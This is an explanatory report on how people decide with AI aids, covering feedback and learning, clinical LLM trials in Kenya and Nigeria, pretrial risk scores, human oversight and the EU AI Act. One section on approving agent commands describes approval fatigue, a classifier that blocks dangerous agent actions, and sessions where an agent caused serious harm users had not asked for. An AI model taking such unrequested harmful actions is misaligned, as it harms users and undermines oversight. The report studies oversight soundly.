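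The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so synergy may not have been positive. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four papers.

None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the comparison is correlational, and the papers with feedback may have found more synergy for other reasons. For example, Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the four, used an AI about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve. People in that experiment also did just as well without explanations. Berger and colleagues checked for other differences between the papers one at a time, and the direction of the results didn't change, but four papers are too few to rule out a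 combination of differences.

Three data sets that recorded every decision in order provide more direct evidence. As the session went on, people increasingly sided with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. The AI's rare weaknesses would take longer to learn. The typical experiment in the meta-analysis had 30 cases. If one scan in ten is blurred and the AI is wrong on 40% of those, a participant would see three blurred scans and one or two errors, hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

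### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave feedback after every case and found much less learning. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

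| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
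| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians thought the drug worked better in the patients whom the AI had labelled as sensitive, and in the second experiment they judged a useless drug to be substantially effective. Only the physicians in the first experiment were asked to rate the AI's reliability, and their average rating was 3.65 out of 5.

The physicians' mistake about the labels is partly excusable. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, and recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 14 points by chance. A physician with good initial reason to trust the labels could reasonably have kept some of that trust. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that somebody had tested the AI.

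Believing in the useless drug is harder to excuse, because most untreated patients recovered too. In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have judged the drug by that figure without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices also made the labels look right. They gave the drug, which worked, to more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" ones. A physician who compared the two groups without accounting for who got the drug would have concluded that the AI was accurate.

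### Kind and wicked learning environments

Whether people learn the right lesson from experience depends on what they can observe. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if what people observe while learning closely matches the situations in which they will use the lesson. Feedback is plentiful and accurate in a kind environment but missing or misleading in a wicked one.

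In one example of a wicked environment, a New York doctor in the early 20th century was famous for recognising typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Seeing more patients would only have made him more confident. In general, a larger sample corrects random errors but not systematic ones.

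Many decisions with an AI have similar problems:

- **Missing outcomes.** A loan officer who refuses an applicant on an AI's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.
- **Late outcomes.** A radiologist who agrees with an AI that a mammogram is clear may not hear of a missed cancer for two years, if at all.
- **Noisy outcomes.** A patient may recover despite the wrong antibiotic, or get worse despite the right one.
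- **Outcomes changed by the decision.** If an AI warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm.
- **A changed system.** After a software update, the lessons people learned about the old version's errors may no longer apply.

People can also cut off their own feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after one bad experience and so never finds out that it is usually good. This could help sustain algorithm aversion, because a doctor who stops consulting an AI after it makes an early mistake gets no further evidence about it.

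Colonoscopy is a kind environment for learning about the AI's false alarms, because a laboratory can report whether a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma. It is a wicked environment for learning about adenomas that she and the AI both missed, because she gets no report on them.

### Building in practice and feedback

An organisation can improve the feedback its staff learn from. A screening clinic could have someone re-read a random sample of the mammograms it had cleared, or mix old cases with known outcomes into the new ones. Hogarth and colleagues found that people who experienced simulated outcomes gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong.

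Bainbridge recommended simulator practice where operators could not run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

For colonoscopy, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. If the AI does raise detection by eight percentage points, practising without it on real patients would leave adenomas undetected in about eight more patients per 100 procedures. Simulated cases avoid this but may be less like the real work.

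Van de Sande and colleagues also question whether all skill loss is harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people can give more attention to the rest, as they did with calculators. A doctor with a good AI might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. This is safe only if she can still manage when the AI fails or misleads her. She has to be able to find adenomas herself to notice that the AI has missed one.

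## Whether decisions improve in clinics and courts

A clinic that keeps separate records of how its doctors perform with and without an aid first has to decide what counts as good performance. Trials of decision support judge success by four kinds of endpoint:

| Endpoint | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Compare each answer with that of a specialist or panel | Experts can be wrong too |
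| Quality of the written record | Have experts read and grade the notes | Notes omit what nobody noticed or wrote down |
| The decision itself | Compare prescriptions, tests or bail orders with a standard, such as a laboratory result | A better decision may make no difference to the person |
| What happens to the person | Follow up recovery, death or rearrest | Many other causes affect it, so small effects are hard to detect |

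The endpoints lower in the table matter more to the patient or defendant, but they take longer and cost more to measure. The Swedish mammography trial, which counted the cancers that screening had missed, needed more than 100,000 women.

### Doctors on written cases

Most experiments with doctors and LLMs use written cases and score the answers against experts' answers. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that LLM help raised diagnostic accuracy (g = 0.20, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). At that effect size, the average doctor with an LLM does better than about 58% of doctors without one.

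Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more selective in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, and their results were much less certain. Only ten peer-reviewed studies met their criteria, and they could pool just two on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment. Those scores rose by 4.9 percentage points on average, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 41. The rated quality of documentation improved with LLM help, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%.

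The searches for both reviews ended in June 2025, and newer models may help more, at least where doctors know little. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease, then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Seeing the same cases a second time may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

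In all these experiments, someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered. In a clinic, the doctor has to do that first, often in a few minutes, and the LLM receives only what the doctor enters.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has built an LLM tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. When an officer finishes a section of the record, AI Consult checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers still make every decision and can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

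In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. A group of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
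|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that when officers did not have the tool, the graders found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

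Because assignment was random, the tool probably caused the improvement in the records. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the tool reads the notes and prompts the officer to change them, and the graders then read the changed notes. An officer who asked about a patient's cough but forgot to write it down can remove an "error" by typing one line. This may be why history-taking improved most. Other changes affected care directly, as when an officer cancelled an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert.

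When GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, graded the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and a model may give higher grades to notes that a similar model helped to shape. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who graded the records.

The tool also needed a lot of promotion. In the first month, officers who had it left almost as many serious ("red") alerts unresolved as the tool would have recorded for officers without it. Penda then coached them and told each one how they ranked among their colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at any point also fell, from 45% to 35%. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts.

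### The same tool in a trial of patients' outcomes

A second study at Penda, which began four days after the first ended, measured what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by telephone on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

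| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw figures and slightly helpful after adjustment, but neither result shows a clear effect.

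This can happen when the two groups work in different places. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the groups ended up unevenly spread. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose one clinic has sicker patients, and most of its officers happen to have the tool:

| Invented example | With the tool | Without it |
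|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3.0%) | 8 failures in 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1.0%) | 12 failures in 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 failures in 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 failures in 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is more reliable. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this count is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic were estimated separately.

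The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. If the tool cuts the odds of failure by 23%, a trial on the same assumptions would need more than 40,000 patients to detect it reliably. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000. The results make a large benefit unlikely, since the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

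Some clinical officers in the second study's control group may also have learned from the tool already. Penda employs only a little over 100 clinical officers, and half of those in the first study had just used the tool for up to eleven weeks. If some of them were in the second study's control group and kept their new habits, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

The notes improved again. Experts graded 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Specific decisions changed less. There was no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the treatment of malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved fewer than 200 patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per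 patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM.

### What officers did with red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified.

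In the panel's view, the officers relied too little on good advice, so patients might benefit more from a tool that people used better. Nobody gave the officers extra encouragement to follow the tool's advice, unlike in the first study. Timing may also have mattered, because Korom and colleagues found during the tool's development that clinicians were reluctant to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient.

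The panel may have been too strict, however. Even if every officer who ignored an alert was wrong to do so, officers who had partly or fully followed the advice made at least 484 of the 716 decisions the panel faulted. An officer who knows that a patient can't afford a test, or has refused one, may sensibly follow only part of the advice.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

A study in Kano, Nigeria, checked the notes against the patients themselves. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics. Each of 660 patients went through these steps:

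1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

Researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The results gave the study a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

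For 95% of patients, the health workers said that the LLM had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, but this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the LLM's comments, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans that omitted a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the plans included more useless tests. Slightly fewer plans risked the most serious harm, a result of borderline statistical significance.

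For 59 patients, academic physicians who had not met the patient graded the plans as well:

| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the LLM's comments | −16 points | −4 points (not significant) |
| Original plans that risked lasting harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after the LLM's comments | −8 points | −7 points (not significant) |

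The researchers chose these patients because the physician had expected serious harm from the original plan or a large change after the LLM's comments, so the table does not describe typical visits. The physicians' figures are also imprecise because there are so few patients, and the two groups' estimates for lasting harm are close. The physicians' ratings of the full sample are better evidence that the LLM made little difference.

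The academic reviewers had read the physician's notes and the test results, so missing information does not fully explain why they were more favourable. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM often suggested more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have better appreciated the long-term risk. The physicians had met these patients and may have doubted that the patients would take the extra drugs.

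For the three diseases tested, the laboratory results support the physicians' view of the LLM. After its comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was a saving, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before giving the drug, but the health worker removed the test and still kept the drug.

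Agreement with a physician is a limited standard, because a suggestion that moved a plan away from the physician's was not always bad. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it, and the physicians had failed to order a test for roughly nine in ten of those who had it.

### Which suggestions health workers followed

The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away, with the rest unclear. Health workers followed 34% of all suggestions. Among those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. Dividing the average numbers followed by the numbers made shows where they could tell the difference:

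| Subject of the suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Health workers showed some ability to tell good suggestions from bad when these concerned drugs or what to tell patients, but almost none when they concerned tests. Their overall figure looks especially poor because they ignored most of the suggestions about symptoms and examination, even though these were usually good. Another LLM classified the suggestions, so these percentages are approximate.

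Abaluck and colleagues suspected that the LLM gave poor advice because the health workers had recorded too little. To test this, they gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient together with the health worker's plan. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better notes would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem.

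### The outcome no judge sees

Judges can also use decision support when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. In many American courts, the judge sees the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without payment or to require cash bail, a sum the person must deposit to go free.

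It is hard to tell whether the score improves these decisions, because the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe. They can see whether someone a judge releases goes on to commit a crime, but they can't see what someone required to post bail would have done if released without it, so they can't tell when bail was unnecessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

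Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can get round the problem. Suppose a court shows judges the score in a random half of 2,000 cases:

| Invented example | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 615 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 145 |
| Cash bail, conduct if released unknown | 250 | 240 |

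Because chance alone decided which cases came with a score, about the same number of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released. Call this number N. Judges without the score required needless bail from N − 600 people, and judges with it from N − 615. Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

needless bail avoided = (N − 600) − (N − 615) = 15

The judges with the score also released five fewer people who went on to commit a crime, so in this example the score prevented 20 errors. We don't know how many errors either group made in total. The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told people their scores and this changed how they behaved.

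Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests from their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

They also estimated how the score would have done by itself, although no court had let it decide. If the score recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is known. It is unknown only if the judge required bail and the score recommended release, which happened in 7% to 9% of cases. The researchers calculated limits on the score's performance by assuming the best and then the worst about those cases. Anywhere within these limits, following the score every time would have led to significantly more needless bail, and to more errors overall for violent crime.

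Llama 3, an LLM given the same facts about each person, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. But it is an old model and had only a few facts about each case, so this result is little evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

The choice between the judge and the score also depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the data support preferring the judge if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. If the crime is considered ten times as bad as needless bail, the data don't clearly support either choice. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the data didn't clearly support preferring the score alone at any of them.

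### A harsher court and a different result

The same score had a more visible effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, judge without the score | 75% | 18% |
| Released without cash bail, judge with the score | 74% | 24% |
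| Agreed with the recommendation, judge without the score | 70% | 42% |
| Agreed with the recommendation, judge with the score | 76% | 48% |

In both Dane County and Utah, agreement with the recommendation rose by about six percentage points. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher on balance than the judge's own decisions, but the changes toward harsher and more lenient decisions nearly cancelled out, and the release rate stayed the same. In Utah, the judges' own decisions were much harsher than the recommendations, so they released more people when they had the score. A court therefore has to know how its judges already decide to predict the effect of a risk score.

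Here too, the extra releases were an improvement only if cash bail would have done more harm than any crimes it would have prevented. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the score generally grew stronger as they gave more weight to the harm of bail, but that the data were inconclusive for many combinations of weights.

They also criticise risk scores as a basis for decisions, because a score predicts what a person will do if released but not what difference bail would make. Two people may have the same score, each with a 30% risk of committing a crime if released. If bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other, the judge has a reason to impose it only on the first. A "triage score" would account for each person's likely conduct both with and without bail. Imai and colleagues have set out how to evaluate decisions in this way but have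 not built such a score. Their calculations also assume that they have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later conduct, which is a stronger assumption than the comparison in Dane County needs. It is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers could read the files the judges had used.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges and risk assessment and concluded that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

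### Judging an aid by its paperwork

In both Kenya and Nigeria, experts who read the notes thought care had improved, while evidence closer to the patient showed little or no clear benefit. An LLM that comments on notes can easily improve them without changing anything else. In the second Kenyan study, clinical officers could copy the LLM's wording into the record, so some of what the experts admired may have been the LLM's own writing. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, fits the results for the graded notes much better than those for the prescriptions.

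Better notes may still help patients. In the first Kenyan study, graders found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but in the second, treatment failed within two weeks in only 2%. Most patients in primary care get better or do not return, whatever the clinician writes. An aid could therefore correct many errors without much effect on that 2%, and some benefits, such as preventing a stroke by treating high blood pressure, would take years to appear. There was no sign of that benefit in Kenya, though, where officers with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed for it, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool.

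Courts can make a similar mistake if they count how often judges follow a score. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it but was no more accurate. Users' opinions are no better a test. All the Kenyan clinicians who answered a survey in the first study said the tool had improved their care. The Nigerian health workers were nearly as enthusiastic about their tool, although it barely changed the physicians' ratings.

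Written records are still useful for finding dangerous advice and checking whether staff use an aid, because they are cheap and every visit produces one. To find out whether patients benefit, a clinic could have a second clinician examine a random sample of them, as in Kano, or run tests beyond those already ordered. It could also study patients who are more likely to get worse. If treatment failed in 10% of patients instead of 2%, a trial would need about a fifth as many patients to detect the same relative improvement.

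## Human oversight of machine recommendations

The health workers in Kano barely filtered the LLM's advice, yet hospitals, courts and companies often count on someone in their position to catch a system's mistakes. Human oversight means giving a person the task and the power to check, override or stop a system. As a protection against errors, it rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer can tell good output from bad.
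2. The reviewer has the time and information to do so.
3. The reviewer has the authority to override the system, and an incentive to do it when the system is wrong.
4. The overrides improve results on balance.

Whether overrides improve results depends on how rare the system's errors are. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but also changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones:

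| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 410 fewer errors |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 49 more errors |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 95 more errors |

The same reviewer who improves a poor system's results makes an excellent system's results worse. This can change when missing an error does more harm than wrongly overriding a correct recommendation. For the system with a 0.1% error rate, the reviewer breaks even if a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override.

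People also defend oversight for reasons other than accuracy. Accountability means somebody has to answer for a decision. Legitimacy means the decision comes from someone with a recognised right to make it, such as a judge. Contestability means the people affected can put their side to someone who can change the outcome. Not all of these reasons require a reviewer on every case. A refused loan applicant needs somebody to hear an appeal, but nobody has to read the applications that no one disputes. Reviewers can fairly be held accountable only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently, so the argument from accountability depends on some of the same premises as the argument from accuracy.

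### Screeners who saw wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a system's errors on the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse there, a screener sees a computer-generated risk score and decides whether the county should investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) compared these with the scores that should have appeared. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

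Screeners had a good chance of noticing the fault. It affected information about a family's previous contact with child welfare services, and screeners could look up the correct information in the county's records, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary. A flaw in the model, such as giving too much weight to one part of a family's history, would not have made the displayed information differ from the records. The study compared displayed scores with corrected ones, so it does not establish that the overrides made children safer.

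Ben Green is much more pessimistic about the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility in the way that policymakers expect. Requiring oversight anyway can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the officials who chose the tool escape some of the blame.

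Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. Agencies would then submit both justifications to public review. The Allegheny screeners are a counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they fit this proposal well. An agency could cite them as evidence for oversight by staff who have their own access to the records, though not for oversight by staff who see only a score.

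### Approving an AI agent's commands

The screeners handled one family at a time, but people who supervise AI agents may face dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

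Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it changed the text of one permission request partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. It also tested the same commands on a classifier, an automated check that can block an agent's actions.

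| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused permission | 137 | 6 |
| Tester gave permission | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would have to read about 7,400 requests to stop one, which would take about 20 hours at ten seconds per request.

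Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Real users may be more careful, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The comparison also leaves out how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

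Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose how they worked and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes before the work starts and deals with what the user wants, so users may pay more attention to it than to the fiftieth command of the day. But they probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a danger.

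### What reviewers have to lose

A reviewer who notices an error may still hesitate to act on it. If she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, there will be a record that she ignored a correct warning.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case that had two versions. In both versions, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. About 75% of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

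Jurors may see it as a sign of care when a radiologist reads a case both before and after seeing the AI's answers, but the extra reading does not necessarily prevent mistakes. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers were about as accurate overall as those who saw them from the start. One of the researchers told AJMC (2026) that reading twice would take longer but reduce legal liability when a radiologist misses something. A hospital might therefore adopt the practice mainly for protection in court.

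AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which jurors judged radiologists more harshly when an AI had disagreed with them. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. When jurors lack that information, an unsure radiologist has a legal reason to go along with the AI, which makes her less useful as a check on it.

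A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation may still be sued if it is wrong. *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (Health Populi, 2026) recounts an exchange in which the legal scholar Michelle Mello asks whether it is fair to sue a doctor who trusted an AI that had been right the last 20 times. If the doctor could not reasonably have caught the AI's mistake, blaming her satisfies the wish to hold somebody accountable without making the next patient any safer.

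### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

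- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

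None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need before they have to comply.

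Article 14 addresses the reviewer's understanding, information and power to intervene, but sets no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch. Its duty on automation bias looks especially weak if companies meet it with a warning or a course. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and still did much worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. Green's objection would apply to a company that relied on such measures, because it could point to a trained overseer without knowing whether that person caught any errors.

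Defenders can reply that the law requires more than a warning, since the system must allow people to oversee it "effectively". They can add that without such a duty, a company could remove people from a decision without showing that the system is safe without them. How much the duty achieves will depend heavily on what regulators accept as evidence that oversight is effective. One option would be to plant known errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and record how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

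### Would patients be better off without the doctor?

A stronger criticism is that oversight makes decisions worse. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that LLMs already match or outperform doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They add that where an AI is better than people, it also does better alone than with a person. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes their conclusion that "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" as AI improves. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical tasks, and perhaps many, by 2030.

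Some reported differences between medical AI and physicians or standard care are large. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In a randomised trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those under standard care took more than 56.

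The argument about oversight relies mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis described earlier. People in those experiments did better with the aids than alone, so "worsen" does not mean that supervised AI would be worse than the care patients get now. Emanuel also argues that doctors who correct a nearly perfect AI will introduce more errors than they remove, which follows from the same arithmetic as the table at the start of this section. This holds unless doctors overrule the AI very selectively, or the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they cause.

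The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that medicine involves more than performing diagnostic tests. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also objected that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that most patients cannot communicate effectively with LLMs. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his forecast concerned the next four years.

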